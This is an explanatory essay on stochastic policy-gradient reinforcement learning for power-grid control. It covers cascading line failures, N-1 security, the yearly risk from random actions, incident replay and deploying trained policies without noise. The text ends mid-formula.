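# Stochastic policy-gradient reinforcement learning for control where one wrong action can cascade

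## How policy gradients produce random actions, and what a cascade is

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a controller learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible. Policy-gradient methods are a family of reinforcement learning algorithms in which the controller draws its actions at random from a probability distribution. The algorithm records how well each run goes and shifts the distribution towards the actions that preceded good results. Engineers use these methods to train robots. Researchers have also tried them on electricity grids since 2019, when the French transmission operator RTE launched the Learning to Run a Power Network (L2RPN) competition.

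A controller trained this way usually still has a probability distribution over actions when training ends. This matters little in many applications, but in a power grid a single bad switching operation can overload a line, whose loss can overload others and eventually cause a blackout. Some researchers therefore doubt that controllers with random actions should be used in power grids. Others answer that operators can switch the randomness off, that it is useful, or that constraints and checks can limit it.

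### One decision in a control room

Suppose three parallel lines, A, B and C, carry 240 megawatts (MW) from distant power stations to a city. The lines are electrically alike, so each carries 80 MW. Lines A and B each have a thermal limit of 100 MW, the most they can carry without overheating, and line C has a limit of 125 MW. Every five minutes an operator may leave the grid as it is, open (disconnect) one line, or *redispatch* 40 MW. Redispatching means raising generation inside the city and lowering it at the distant stations, so the lines carry less power.

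Reinforcement learning treats such a task as a Markov decision process, which van der Sar, Zocca and Bhulai (2025), in *Optimizing Power Grid Topologies with Reinforcement Learning*, set out for grid control. The *state* $s_t$ is what the controller observes at step $t$: flows, generation, demand, and which elements connect to which. For a small test grid of 14 substations, Subramanian, Viebahn and colleagues (2020), in *Exploring grid topology reconfiguration using a simple deep reinforcement learning approach*, gave their controller 324 such numbers. The *action* $a_t$ is the operator's choice. A transition probability $p(s_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t)$ describes what the grid does next, and a *reward* $r_t$ scores the result, for instance by the spare capacity left on the lines. The *return* is the sum of rewards over a whole run,

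$$G=\sum_t \gamma^t r_t ,$$

where the discount factor $\gamma$, at most 1, makes later rewards count for less.

A *policy* is the rule a controller uses to choose an action in each state. A deterministic policy always chooses the same action in the same state, while a stochastic policy, written $\pi(a\mid s)$, gives each action a probability and draws one at random according to those probabilities. Training searches for the policy with the highest expected return.

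### The gradient, and why it needs random draws

In practice the policy is a neural network with adjustable parameters $\theta$. Its expected return $J(\theta)$ depends on them, and a policy-gradient method moves $\theta$ in the direction in which $J$ rises:

$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}\Big[G\sum_t \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)\Big].$$

Lee (2026), in *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics*, derives the policy gradient from the probability of a complete run, which is the product of the initial state's probability, the policy's probability for each action, and the system's probability for each transition. The gradient of a probability $p$ equals $p\,\nabla\log p$, and the logarithm turns the product into a sum. The terms that describe the physical system do not contain $\theta$, so their gradients are zero, and only the gradients of the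 policy's log-probabilities remain. The learner therefore needs a simulator it can run, but not the equations of power flow or their derivatives.

To estimate the expectation, the learner runs a batch of episodes, multiplies the log-probability gradient of each action by the return, and averages. Actions that came before high returns become more probable. The estimate is correct on average but noisy, so the usual remedy is to replace the return with the *advantage*, an estimate of how much better an action turned out than the policy's average from that state. This matters especially for cascades. *Real-Time Cascade Mitigation in Power Systems Using Influence Graph* (Zhou, He and colleagues, 2025) scores a run by the damage it does, so every step at which a cascade spreads brings a negative reward. If the learner used the raw return, every action taken in a damaging run would become less probable,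 even the good ones. Good actions would lose less probability than bad ones on average, but the difference would emerge only after many runs.

The formula needs sampled actions because its expectation is over the actions the policy itself takes. A controller that always leaves the three lines alone produces no data on what a redispatch would have achieved, and averaging can't supply it. The formula also requires a log-probability that changes smoothly with $\theta$, which a rule that jumps from one discrete action to another doesn't have. Training a deterministic policy by gradients requires a different formula, which uses a learned estimate of how the value changes with a continuous action.

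### The two usual distributions

For a choice among separate actions the standard construction is the *softmax*. The network computes one score $h_a$ for each action, and

$$\pi(a\mid s)=\frac{e^{h_a}}{\sum_b e^{h_b}} .$$

Suppose that in the control-room example the trained network gives doing nothing a score of 5, redispatch a score of 4, and opening each line a score of 0. The probabilities are then about 72% for doing nothing, 26.5% for redispatch, and 0.5% for opening each line. An exponential is never zero, so a softmax over finite scores gives every action some probability, even a very poor one.

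Designers can remove an action by masking it. Zhou and colleagues train a controller that may disconnect one line at a time or do nothing. When a line is already out, they replace the score for disconnecting it with a large negative number, which makes that action's probability effectively zero. Their mask covers impossible actions but not disastrous ones that are possible, since masking those would require knowing in advance which they are.

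For a continuous action, such as the size of a redispatch, the usual choice is a Gaussian distribution. The network computes a mean and a spread for each state, and the controller draws from the bell curve around the mean. A plain Gaussian has no upper or lower bound, so Lee draws a number $z$ from it and passes that through a function that flattens out at the limits of the equipment:

$$a=m+d\tanh z ,$$

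where $m$ is the middle of the permitted range and $d$ is half its width. If the city's generators can move by 60 MW in either direction, then $m=0$ and $d=60$. A mean of 0.8 for $z$ corresponds to a redispatch of about 40 MW, and with a standard deviation of 0.2 roughly 95 draws in 100 fall between 23 and 50 MW. The construction guarantees that the generators can carry out the action. Whether the grid can bear it is a separate matter.

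### Why some randomness is left when training ends

Most recent work uses *proximal policy optimization* (PPO), which adds a brake to the basic gradient. After a batch of runs, PPO compares the new policy with the one that collected the data through the ratio $\varrho=\pi_\theta(a\mid s)/\pi_{\text{old}}(a\mid s)$, and it maximizes the average of

$$\min\big(\varrho\,\hat A,\ \mathrm{clip}(\varrho,\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,\hat A\big),$$

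where $\hat A$ is the estimated advantage and the clip function holds the ratio between $1-\epsilon$ and $1+\epsilon$. With $\epsilon=0.2$, the value that Zhou and colleagues use on their smaller grid, a redispatch with probability 26.5% and a positive advantage earns no further credit once its probability passes 31.8%. The next batch starts from the new value. Lee points out that clipping removes the incentive for a large change without forbidding it, and that it is no safety filter: it concerns the distance between successive policies and has nothing to do with what an action does to the equipment.

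Many implementations add an *entropy bonus*. Entropy measures how spread out a distribution is,

$$\mathcal H(\pi)=-\sum_a \pi(a\mid s)\log\pi(a\mid s),$$

and the learner maximizes return plus a coefficient $c$ times this quantity. The bonus keeps the controller from settling on one action before it has tried the alternatives. Even a cautious design depends on this. Zhou and colleagues begin by teaching their network to do nothing in every state, and they include an entropy term in that preliminary stage so that the other actions keep enough probability for the later learning to explore them.

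Yet the best policy for an ordinary decision problem need not be random at all. The survey by van der Sar and colleagues gives the Bellman optimality equation, which states that the optimal value of a state is the value of its best action:

$$V^*(s)=\max_a \mathbb{E}\big[r(s,a)+\gamma V^*(s')\big].$$

The value of a policy that mixes several actions is a weighted average of their values, which cannot exceed the highest of them. Always choosing the best action is therefore at least as good as mixing, provided that the controller observes the full state and that no opponent or extra constraint changes the problem. Zhou and colleagues computed the exact optimum for a five-node grid, which has few enough states to enumerate. The optimal policy chooses a single action with probability 1 in every state, and it halts the cascade but disconnects one line.

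Training does not bring a softmax policy to probability 1 on any action, because that would require an infinite gap between scores. The gradient also shrinks as an action becomes less likely, because within one state the gradient for an action's score equals the action's probability times its advantage. In the example above, a given disadvantage pushes down a line opening at 0.5% about 55 times more weakly than it would push down redispatch at 26.5%. A catastrophic result partly offsets this by enlarging the advantage term, but the learner must first sample the action to discover the result.

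The entropy bonus changes which policy is optimal. In a one-step problem, the distribution that maximizes return plus $c$ times entropy gives each action a weight proportional to $e^{Q(a)/c}$, where $Q(a)$ is the action's value. With $c=0.01$, an action that is worse than the best by 0.05 is chosen about 1/148 as often, while an action that is worse by 1 is almost never chosen. In theory, then, the remaining randomness falls mostly on actions that are nearly as good as the best. This holds only as far as the learner has valued the actions correctly, which is least certain for those it has seldom tried.

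Late in training, the average reward of Subramanian and colleagues' controller levelled off slightly below that of its best runs. They attribute the gap to remaining exploration probabilities, which made a few runs fail. In tests after training, runs on the same scenario could still differ. They trained the controller with the cross-entropy method, which refits the network to its most successful runs and does not follow a policy gradient, so the observation concerns sampled actions in general, not PPO in particular.

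### Randomness in the grid and randomness in the controller

A power grid is uncertain whatever controls it, because demand and wind change and storms take out lines. In Zhou and colleagues' simulation, an overloaded line trips with a probability that rises with its loading, from zero at 100% of its limit to 40% at 120% and certainty at 150% or more. They also note that if the controller observed everything the power-flow calculation needs, those observations would determine the grid's response to an action exactly, so some of what looks random to the controller is due to missing information.

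A deterministic policy on such a grid still has uncertain results, because lightning can open a line under any policy. A stochastic policy adds variation that the designer can control. If line A opens because the controller drew an action with a probability of 0.5%, the designer could have prevented it by having the controller take the most probable action instead.

The risk from random actions also depends on when they are drawn. During training in a simulator, a disastrous action forces a restart, and the learner gains information from it. At deployment, the designer can keep sampling actions or stop. Lee remarks that a robot may use its mean action once training is over, but warns that the mean does not in general perform the same as the distribution, so engineers have to test the version they intend to run. Continued learning on the live system is harder. PPO uses each batch of data for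 only a few passes and then needs fresh actions drawn from the current policy, so an operator who wanted it to keep learning from the real grid would have to accept random actions there.

### How a cascade spreads

Electricity divides among the available lines according to physical laws, so nobody can direct it from a particular power station to a particular customer. When a line disconnects, its share moves immediately to the remaining lines. An overloaded line heats up and sags. The introductory tutorial *1 Power Grid 101 notebook.ipynb* explains that the line may then touch a tree and start a fire, so protection devices automatically disconnect it when its flow stays above the thermal limit for a set time. This protects the line but increases the load on its neighbours.

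A *cascade* is a chain of such failures, in which each one overloads other parts and makes them fail. Zhou and colleagues divide a cascade into generations, or groups of almost simultaneous outages, and cite records of real outages in which generations are typically 10 to 20 minutes apart. *Controlled Tripping of Overheated Lines Mitigates Power Outages* (2011) also describes a short period for correction, because overheated lines do not trip instantly, but one of them almost certainly will within a few minutes if no operator acts.

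Most of the experiments with learning controllers use Grid2Op, an open-source simulator from RTE that advances in five-minute steps. The default settings in its source code allow a line to exceed its thermal limit for two steps before the simulator disconnects it. A line that reaches twice its limit is disconnected immediately. After any forced disconnection, the line stays out for ten steps, or 50 minutes. The controller may change one substation and one line per step.

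Under these rules, one wrong action can cause a cascade in the three-line example. The controller opens line A, so lines B and C now carry 120 MW each, which is 120% of B's limit and 96% of C's. If nothing relieves B within ten minutes, the simulator disconnects it, leaving C with all 240 MW, or 192% of its limit. That is just under the level for immediate disconnection, so C lasts another ten minutes. When it disconnects, the city has no lines left and the run ends, which Grid2Op users call *game over*. Subramanian and colleagues list four conditions that cause a game over: some demand goes unserved, a generator loses its connection, switching splits the grid into islands, or the power-flow equations have no solution.

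How easily the controller can recover from a wrong action depends on the simulator's rules. Subramanian and colleagues disconnect a line immediately at 150% of its limit instead of 200%, and under that setting line C would fail at the same instant as line B. Other rules limit how soon the controller can reverse an action. In the first L2RPN competition, described in *Learning to run a power network challenge for training topology controllers* (2019), the controller has two steps to react to an overload but must wait three steps before using the same equipment again. *RL for Mitigating Cascading Failures* (2024) likewise imposes 15 minutes of downtime after the controller switches a line, and 60 minutes after an overload trips one. If lines tolerate an overload for ten minutes and the waiting time is fifteen, the controller cannot close line A again before line B trips, and would need another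 remedy, such as redispatch.

Opening the same line can stop a cascade in one grid state and start one in another, so a designer cannot solve the problem by forbidding the controller to open lines. Disconnecting a well-chosen line changes the routes that power can take and may relieve an overload elsewhere. Disconnecting lines is the only active measure available to Zhou and colleagues' controller, and it reduces the spread of cascades on both of their larger test grids.

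Simulated cascades are simpler than real ones. Subramanian and colleagues calculate the grid's steady state at each step and leave out fast dynamics and voltage problems. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that every cascade model simplifies the mechanisms to some extent. A controller that prevents line overloads in Grid2Op addresses one important way grids fail, and engineers have to examine the others separately.

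### N-1 security

Transmission operators act before an overload occurs. They follow *N-1 security*, the rule that a grid must stay within its limits after the loss of any single component. At 240 MW, the city's supply fails this test even though no line carries more than 80% of its limit. Losing any one line would put 120 MW on each of the other two and overload A, B or both. At 200 MW, losing any one line would put 100 MW on each of the others, which they can carry. The 40 MW redispatch therefore makes the grid secure, but the 23 MW redispatch at the low end of the Gaussian draws above would leave 217 MW on the lines and fail the test.

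N-1 security also limits the damage from one wrong action. If the controller opens line A while the three lines carry 200 MW, nothing overloads. But the mistake uses up the reserve the operator held against lightning or a fault, and until line A is back in service, losing a second line puts all 200 MW on the third.

The standard rules of the L2RPN competitions are weaker than N-1 security, which covers the loss of any single component. Van der Sar and colleagues classify the rules as N-0, meaning the grid only has to stay within its limits in its current state. The organizers of one 2020 competition added an opponent that attacks certain lines during a run, which forces the controller to keep some margin. This is still a looser requirement than N-1 security because the controller only has to survive a sample of attacks.

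## The case against random actions where errors cascade

The three-line grid can absorb one wrong switching operation when its lines carry 200 MW, but not when they carry 240 MW. Some researchers think a controller for a system like this should not choose any of its actions at random. Montenegro, Mussi and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Optimal Deterministic Policies with Stochastic Policy Gradients*, write that stochastic policies "typically do not meet the reliability, safety, and traceability standards" of autonomous driving, industrial plants and robotic controllers. They study how to train with random actions and remove the randomness before deployment, so their objection is to stochastic policies running on the real system, not to policy gradients. They state this objection in their introduction as common knowledge, without naming a particular standard.

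Melzi's master's thesis, *Deterministic Policy Optimization* (2019), also from the Politecnico di Milano, gives fuller reasons. It distinguishes three sources of uncertainty: the system itself, incomplete knowledge (*parameter uncertainty*), which a learner can reduce by trying things out, and the random choice of actions (*agent uncertainty*). Melzi argues that "even a single execution of a random and unsafe action" may ruin the task or cause harm, and that this is often less acceptable than harm from the other two sources. Companies also want to know in advance what their equipment will do. Melzi objects to random actions when a controller learns on the real system, but not when it learns in a simulator. He concedes that the best behaviour may require randomness when the controller cannot observe the full state or when several agents interact.

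Other control papers make similar remarks. *Deterministic Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods for Continuous-Space Constrained MDPs* (2024) calls random actions "often prohibitive in practice", especially in safety-critical domains. *AssistMe* (2022), on driver assistance, rules out reinforcement learning altogether, partly because exploration does not suit safety-critical applications and partly because training takes too many iterations. *Reinforcement learning for control of partial differential equations* (2026) says deterministic policies are the usual choice for controlling systems such as fluids and heat flows, but adds that stochastic policies may help robustness. These are mostly short remarks in introductions, so they are better evidence that the opinion is widespread than that it is right.

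### From industrial control to cascades

None of these works discusses cascades, and nobody seems to have published the objection for cascading systems. *RL for Mitigating Cascading Failures* comes closest, warning that random switching quickly causes severe overloads and blackouts because each switching operation abruptly redistributes the flows. But the warning is about training in a simulator, with a method that usually takes the action with the highest estimated value and occasionally picks one at random. The stated harm is to learning, because the run ends before the learner has seen enough of the grid.

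The experiment supports that narrower point. On a 36-substation grid, with runs of up to 8,062 steps, an agent that had explored blindly survived 5,929 steps on average, compared with 4,734 for doing nothing. The same algorithm survived 6,657 steps when the designers steered its exploration towards line operations that a linear approximation predicted would relieve the most heavily loaded line.

Others who work on cascades have not avoided stochastic policies. Zhou and colleagues chose PPO for cascade mitigation. Meng, Xu and Zhu (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Power Grid Multi-Stage Cascading Failure Mitigation*, trained a deterministic policy, but their stated reason was that they wanted continuous actions. The cascade version of the objection is therefore an inference from the general one and has to be judged on its premises.

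The argument against random actions is that a policy will eventually choose any harmful action to which it gives nonzero probability. In a grid, that one choice may do damage that no later action can repair. Training may not remove the action, because frequent small gains can outweigh a rare disaster in the expected return.

### Rare actions come up eventually

If a controller takes a harmful action with probability $p$ at each of $n$ independent decisions, the chance that it never takes that action is $(1-p)^n$, which shrinks towards zero as $n$ grows. The softmax controller in the control-room example opened line A with a probability of 0.5%. If the state never changed, it would open the line about once every 200 decisions, or every 17 hours.

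*EigenSafe* (2025), a paper on estimating the safety of learned controllers, notes that the probability of staying safe forever is typically zero in every state unless the controller can guarantee safety. A probability that is zero everywhere can't be used to tell good controllers from bad ones, so a useful comparison must cover a finite period, such as a year.

The objection depends on $p$ being above zero, which is true of softmax and Gaussian policies but not of every stochastic policy. *Towards Safe Reinforcement Learning Using NMPC and Policy Gradients* (2019) constructs policies that sample only from a set of safe actions, so the probability of an unsafe action is exactly zero. According to the paper, such a policy is not always easy to build if it must run with little computation. The designer also has to know the safe set in advance. The objection therefore applies to policies that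 can sample unsafe actions, as the standard ones can by default.

### Damage that later actions cannot repair

A wrong action matters most when nothing done afterwards can make up for it. *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future* (2022) gives this idea a precise form. Let

$$\mu^*(s,a)=\min_\pi \Pr(\text{the system ever reaches an unsafe state}\mid s,a,\pi)$$

be the lowest probability of eventual failure that any policy can achieve after taking action $a$ in state $s$. The pair is *p-irrecoverable* if $\mu^*(s,a)\ge p$.

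By this definition, the same switching operation can be harmless or fatal. Suppose the controller opens line A at 240 MW and must wait 15 minutes before closing it again. If the city's generators have 40 MW to spare, redispatching them brings the other two lines down to 100 MW each, and $\mu^*$ is zero as long as nothing else goes wrong. If those generators are already at full output and demand stays constant, line B trips before line A can return, the city loses power, and $\mu^*$ is 1.

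Research on cascades supports the premise only in part. *Limits of Predictability of Cascading Overload Failures in Spatially-Embedded Networks* (2017) cites earlier studies in which a disturbance either does insignificant damage or sets off a severe cascade, with little in between, and adds that cascades spread too fast for real-time countermeasures to be practical. But in the simulations in *A study of cascading failures in real and synthetic power grid topologies* (2016), every cascade that grew into a large blackout first went through a latent period in which few lines failed, the damage stayed local and consumers lost little supply. Zhou and colleagues' figure of 10 to 20 minutes between generations of outages also leaves time to respond. So a wrong action can often be repaired for a while if the controller recognizes the danger and still has a remedy, though a stochastic controller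 has to sample that remedy from a distribution too.

Random errors do much less harm in a smooth tracking task. Suppose a robot arm following a path corrects half of its remaining error at every step, while noise adds a fresh error with a standard deviation of 1 mm. The variance $v$ of its position error settles where $v=v/4+1$, which gives a standard deviation of about 1.15 mm however long the arm runs. Errors in opposite directions offset each other. *Fade to... Red?* (2026), a work on robot exploration, reports that such independent noise, known as white noise, tends to cancel out over time. This is a drawback for exploration because the robot rarely gets far from what it already does.

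Even in robotics, the cancellation has limits. *Fade to... Red?* points out that white noise makes motors jerk, which causes vibration and wear and can be unsafe. Noise correlated between steps gives smoother motion, but its errors last longer and carry the robot further from its path.

On a grid, two errors of opposite sign may not cancel. If a redispatch at noon is 10 MW too small and a line trips as a result, a redispatch that is 10 MW too large at 12:15 does not reconnect the line. The mathematics behind the general case for noise-based training relies on assumptions that exclude this problem. Montenegro and colleagues assume that a small change in the action changes the reward and the (log) transition probabilities at most proportionately. Melzi likewise restricts his method to environments in which the same action has similar effects in similar states. A line that trips above a fixed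 loading violates both assumptions at that loading.

A grid operating well inside its limits, though, behaves much like the robot arm. A redispatch that is 2 MW too large wastes a little fuel when the grid is lightly loaded. The objection is strongest close to a limit and for switching operations, where a line can't be partly opened.

### How expected return can favour a rare disaster

Whether training eliminates actions that risk a blackout depends on how the reward compares a blackout with ordinary operation. *Improving Robustness of Reinforcement Learning for Power System Control with Adversarial Training* (2021), which used PPO, sets the reward to a fixed amount minus operating costs for every normal step and to zero in a blackout. The penalty for a blackout is therefore mainly the loss of the reward that the controller would have received afterwards.

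That price can be surprisingly low. Suppose that a cautious controller earns 1 per five-minute step and never causes a blackout. With a discount factor of 0.99, a common choice, its return is $1/(1-0.99)=100$. A bolder controller runs the lines harder, saves on operating costs and earns 1.02 per step, but at each step it has a probability $q$ of causing a blackout that ends its earnings for good. Its return is

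$$\frac{1.02}{1-0.99\,(1-q)} ,$$

which exceeds 100 whenever $q$ is below about 0.0002. The learner would therefore prefer the bolder controller even if it blacked out the grid once every 4,950 steps, or about every 17 days. Raising the discount factor to 0.999 moves the break-even point to one blackout in roughly 173 days, which no grid operator would accept either.

A designer can impose a large penalty for blackouts, or replace expected return with an objective that gives the worst runs extra weight. A limit on average cost is not enough by itself, because it allows occasional violations as long as the total stays low. *Policy Gradients for Probabilistic Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2022) therefore describes such limits as often unsuitable for safety-critical use, and *Learning Control Policies for Stochastic Systems with Reach-avoid Guarantees* (2022) makes a similar criticism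 of constraints that hold only in expectation.

But a deterministic policy trained on the same reward would make the same trade and load the lines just as heavily. *Action Set Based Policy Optimization for Safe Power Grid Management* (2021), whose method won both tracks of the 2020 L2RPN competition, describes the danger without mentioning randomness. The paper's concern is that in an emergency, a learned policy may select an action that violates the constraints, which worsens the overloads and leads to a large blackout. Optimizing expected return helps explain why a dangerous action survives training, but that is no reason to think that removing the random draw would remove the danger.

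### The risk over a year

The part of the danger that does come from random draws can be estimated. A controller that decides every five minutes makes $12\times24\times365=105{,}120$ decisions a year. Suppose that each action equals an intended value plus independent Gaussian noise, and that a line overloads if the noise exceeds $k$ standard deviations in one particular direction. The chance of a crossing at one decision is $q=1-\Phi(k)$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, and the chance of at least one crossing in $n$ decisions is

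$$P=1-(1-q)^n .$$

| Margin in standard deviations | Chance at one decision | Yearly chance, 105,120 decisions | Yearly chance, 200 decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 in 740 | practically 100% | 24% |
| 4 | 1 in 32,000 | 96% | 0.6% |
| 5 | 1 in 3.5 million | 3% | 0.006% |

A controller that acts every five minutes with a margin of 4 standard deviations has a 96% chance of crossing that margin within a year. A margin of 5 cuts the chance to 3%. Acting less often helps about as much. With 200 interventions a year, the chance of crossing a margin of 4 is 0.6%. Designers can reduce the number of interventions by letting the controller act only when a line's loading passes an activation threshold.

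Keeping a safety margin against random actions costs money. In the earlier redispatch example, N-1 security required at least 40 MW, and the Gaussian controller aimed at almost exactly that, so about half of its draws would fall short. The controller draws a number $z$ with a standard deviation of 0.2, and a tanh function then keeps the result below the generators' 60 MW limit. A margin of 4 standard deviations therefore means raising the mean of $z$ from 0.8 to 1.6, or aiming at about 55 MW. With a quarter of the standard deviation, a mean of 1.0, or about 46 MW, would give the same margin. An operator who keeps the noise therefore pays for extra redispatch every time, including the great majority of times when nothing would have gone wrong.

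For a softmax over switching operations, the corresponding quantity is the gap between scores. In the example, opening line A scored 5 below doing nothing. With a decision every five minutes, training would have to widen that gap to about 16 to bring the yearly chance of opening the line under 1%. With 200 decisions a year, a gap of just under 10 would be enough.

The least realistic assumption behind these figures is that the margin never changes. If it is 5 standard deviations for 99% of the year and 3 for the remaining 1%, the yearly chance of a crossing rises from 3% to 77%, and nearly all of that risk comes from the 1%. A changing margin also weakens the case for acting rarely, because controllers that intervene only when needed do so when the grid is under stress. *Blackout Mitigation via Physics-guided RL* (Dwivedi, Paternain and Tajer, 2024) suggests starting remedial action when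 the most heavily loaded line reaches 90 to 100% of its limit. If the margin on those 200 occasions is only 3 standard deviations, the yearly chance of a crossing is 24%, compared with 3% for acting every five minutes with a margin of 5.

The risk also depends on whether the noise is independent from one action to the next. Some methods add noise to the policy's parameters and draw it once per run instead of once per action. If one draw shifted every action in a day by the same amount, there would be 365 draws a year, and with a margin of 4 the chance of a bad draw in a year would be about 1.1%. A bad draw would last all day, so incidents would be fewer but longer.

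Not every crossing starts a cascade. If one in twenty did, the 96% in the table would correspond to about a 15% chance of a cascade in a year. That is still far too high for a national grid, but the estimate depends heavily on the fraction of crossings that start cascades, which the noise calculation does not supply. An operator would also have to weigh the added risk against the cascades that the controller prevents. This comparison favours a stochastic policy only if the noise itself improves the controller's performance. Otherwise, the operator could avoid the added risk by switching the noise off.

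### Reconstructing an incident

Montenegro and colleagues also say that stochastic policies fail to meet traceability standards. After a blackout, investigators will ask why the controller opened line A. If the policy is deterministic, they can feed it the recorded measurements and get the same action. They can then change one measurement at a time to see which ones affected the decision.

If the policy is stochastic, the same replay shows that it had a 0.5% probability of opening line A. That result is equally consistent with an unlucky draw by a controller working as designed, a software fault, or a forged command. Repeating the replay does not show which of these happened, and it would take about 600 attempts just to have a 95% chance of seeing the action once.

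Good records answer much of this complaint. *Retriever* (2026), a work on software for robots, points out that any stochastic policy is a deterministic function with an additional random input:

$$a_t=f(s_t,\epsilon_t).$$

If the controller records $\epsilon_t$ or its random-number generator's seed, investigators can repeat the decision exactly. Recording $\epsilon_t$ for one decision every five minutes adds 105,120 numbers a year, which takes little storage. Recording the drawn value and the chosen action is safer than recording the seed alone, because investigators can use the seed only if they also know how many random numbers the program had used since it started.

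Investigators would also need the full set of measurements, the network's parameters and the software version, as they would for a deterministic policy. Both kinds of policy can also give slightly different results on different hardware unless engineers choose numerical routines that always compute in the same order. With a complete log, investigators can tell an unlucky draw from a forged command, because a forged command has no matching draw. They can also check the controller's stated probabilities over many decisions. If the stated probability of opening line A is 0.5%, then 10,000 such decisions should contain about 50 openings, and a much larger number would point to a fault.

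Investigators can explain why opening line A had a probability of 0.5%, but the log contains no reason why the policy chose it that afternoon beyond a random number. Explaining the probability is more useful in practice, because engineers can correct the probability and somebody approved it.

Records are also made after the controller acts, so they don't help the operator on shift predict its next action. *Beyond Expected Return* (2023), which proposes measures of how much a policy's behaviour varies between runs, notes that a policy can vary a great deal and still satisfy its safety constraints. But an operator who has to plan a line repair around the controller's next action may object to the unpredictability.

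## Training with noise and deploying without it

One reply to the objection is that a controller needs random actions only while it is learning. The designer lets it explore in a simulator and then switches the randomness off, without retraining, before connecting it to the real system. A Gaussian policy then always uses its mean, and a softmax policy always takes its most probable action.

For a controller with output limits, the noise-free action differs slightly from the average of the random ones. In the earlier redispatch example, the noise-free action, computed from the mean, is 39.8 MW, but the random redispatches average about 39.0 MW. The tanh function flattens towards the 60 MW limit, so a draw above the mean raises the redispatch by less than an equally distant draw below the mean lowers it.

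### Common practice

*Policy Gradient (PG) Agents*, a documentation page for MathWorks' commercial reinforcement learning software, describes a setting called UseExplorationPolicy. The exported controller samples its actions if this is set to true and always takes the most likely action if it is set to false. The setting affects simulation and deployment but not training.

Montenegro and colleagues call deployment without noise common practice and cite the widely used open-source library Stable-Baselines3 and a 2016 set of benchmark tasks as examples. *Stochastic Policies, Deterministic Minds* (Jang, Yang and Choi, 2025) describes a shift toward a similar practice in research on Atari video games. Early researchers tested their programs with about 5% random actions so that the programs would not repeat the same moves forever, while later ones mostly removed the randomness.

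Nuclear fusion research offers a hardware example of the division between training and deployment. A tokamak is a ring-shaped machine that holds hot plasma in place with magnetic fields, and poor control can let the plasma escape and damage the machine. Tracey, Michi and colleagues (2023), in *Towards practical reinforcement learning for tokamak magnetic control*, trained controllers for TCV, a research tokamak in Lausanne. Each controller reads 92 sensor values and sets the voltages of 19 coil circuits 10,000 times a second, so it makes as many decisions in one second as a grid controller acting every five minutes makes in five weeks.

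The training algorithm collects data from 1,000 copies of a plasma simulator. Once training ends, the controller runs on the tokamak without computing rewards or learning further, so random actions there would not improve it. Subbotin, Sorokin and colleagues report experiments with a learned controller on another tokamak, DIII-D, in *Advanced Magnetic Plasma Control Enabled by Reinforcement Learning*.

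The simulator used to train the TCV controller was also randomized, with sensor noise added at every step and plasma properties such as electrical resistivity drawn afresh for each run. This randomness prepares the controller for conditions on the machine, and the benefit remains when the policy's own noise is switched off. The TCV experiments tested changes to the reward, the controller's inputs and the training time. They are evidence that a controller can learn in simulation and then work on hardware, but they don't measure how much random actions would have worsened control there.

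### Noise on actions and noise on parameters

Montenegro and colleagues analyse what happens when a designer removes the noise. They start from a deterministic policy $\mu_\theta$ with parameters $\theta$ and compare two ways of adding noise to it. *Action-based exploration* adds a new random number to the action at every step:

$$a_t=\mu_\theta(s_t)+\epsilon_t .$$

*Parameter-based exploration* adds noise to the parameters once, at the start of a run, and then follows the resulting deterministic policy to the end:

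$$a_t=\mu_{\theta+\epsilon}(s_t).$$

In both cases the noise averages zero and has a size $\sigma$, which for a Gaussian is the standard deviation.

A controller might redispatch $\theta$ megawatts for every megawatt above 200 on the three lines to the city. With $\theta=1$, it redispatches 40 MW when the lines carry 240 MW. Action noise of 5 MW would make most of those redispatches fall between 35 and 45 MW, with a new error each time. Parameter noise might instead change $\theta$ to 1.1 for a whole run. The controller would then redispatch 44 MW at 240 MW and 22 MW at 220 MW, consistently 10% too much.

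The learner also updates the parameters differently. For Gaussian parameter noise, the gradient is

$$\nabla_\theta J_P(\theta)=\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\theta'-\theta}{\sigma^2}\,G\right],$$

where $J_P$ is the expected return with parameter noise, $\theta'=\theta+\epsilon$ is the set of parameters drawn for a run, and $G$ is that run's return. The update moves $\theta$ towards the parameter sets that did well. It needs no probabilities for individual actions, because every run in training follows a deterministic rule.

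### What removing the noise can cost

Let $J_D(\theta)$ be the expected return of the deterministic policy and $J_A(\theta)$ its expected return with action noise. Montenegro and colleagues prove that

$$|J_D(\theta)-J_A(\theta)|\le L\sqrt{d}\,\sigma ,$$

where $d$ is the number of separate quantities in an action and $L$ is the most that the return can change per unit of change in the actions. The bound follows because the average size of the noise is at most $\sqrt d\,\sigma$.

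Training with noise finds the parameters that are best with noise, which may not be best without it. Call them $\theta_A$, and call the best parameters for a deterministic policy $\theta_D$. With noise, $\theta_A$ does at least as well as $\theta_D$. When the designer removes the noise, the return of each can change by at most $L\sqrt d\,\sigma$. In the worst case one falls and the other rises, so the deployed policy can be worse than the best deterministic policy by at most

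$$J_D(\theta_D)-J_D(\theta_A)\le 2L\sqrt{d}\,\sigma .$$

Montenegro and colleagues also construct a problem in which the loss is at least $0.28\,L\sqrt d\,\sigma$, so a better proof could improve the constant but not remove the dependence on $\sigma$. Similar bounds hold for parameter noise, with $d$ replaced by the number of parameters and $L$ by the return's sensitivity to them.

The bound is useful only when the noise is very small. $L$ can grow as $1/(1-\gamma)^2$, which is 10,000 for a discount factor of 0.99. If every reward lies between −1 and 1, no two policies can differ in return by more than 200, so a bound above 200 adds no information. With the other constants near 1, the guarantee on the deployed policy is informative only when $\sqrt d\,\sigma$ is below about 0.01. The actual loss may be much smaller than the bound, but the designer would have to measure it.

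### How much noise to train with

Less noise brings the training problem closer to the deployment problem but makes learning slower. The gradient for a Gaussian policy contains the factor $(a-\mu)/\sigma^2$, whose typical size is $1/\sigma$. As $\sigma$ shrinks, the learner has to infer the direction of improvement from smaller differences between actions, and the variance of its gradient estimate grows as $1/\sigma^2$.

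Under their stronger smoothness assumptions, Montenegro and colleagues show that the number of training runs needed to come within $\delta$ of the best return grows as

$$\frac{d}{\sigma^2\,\delta^3},$$

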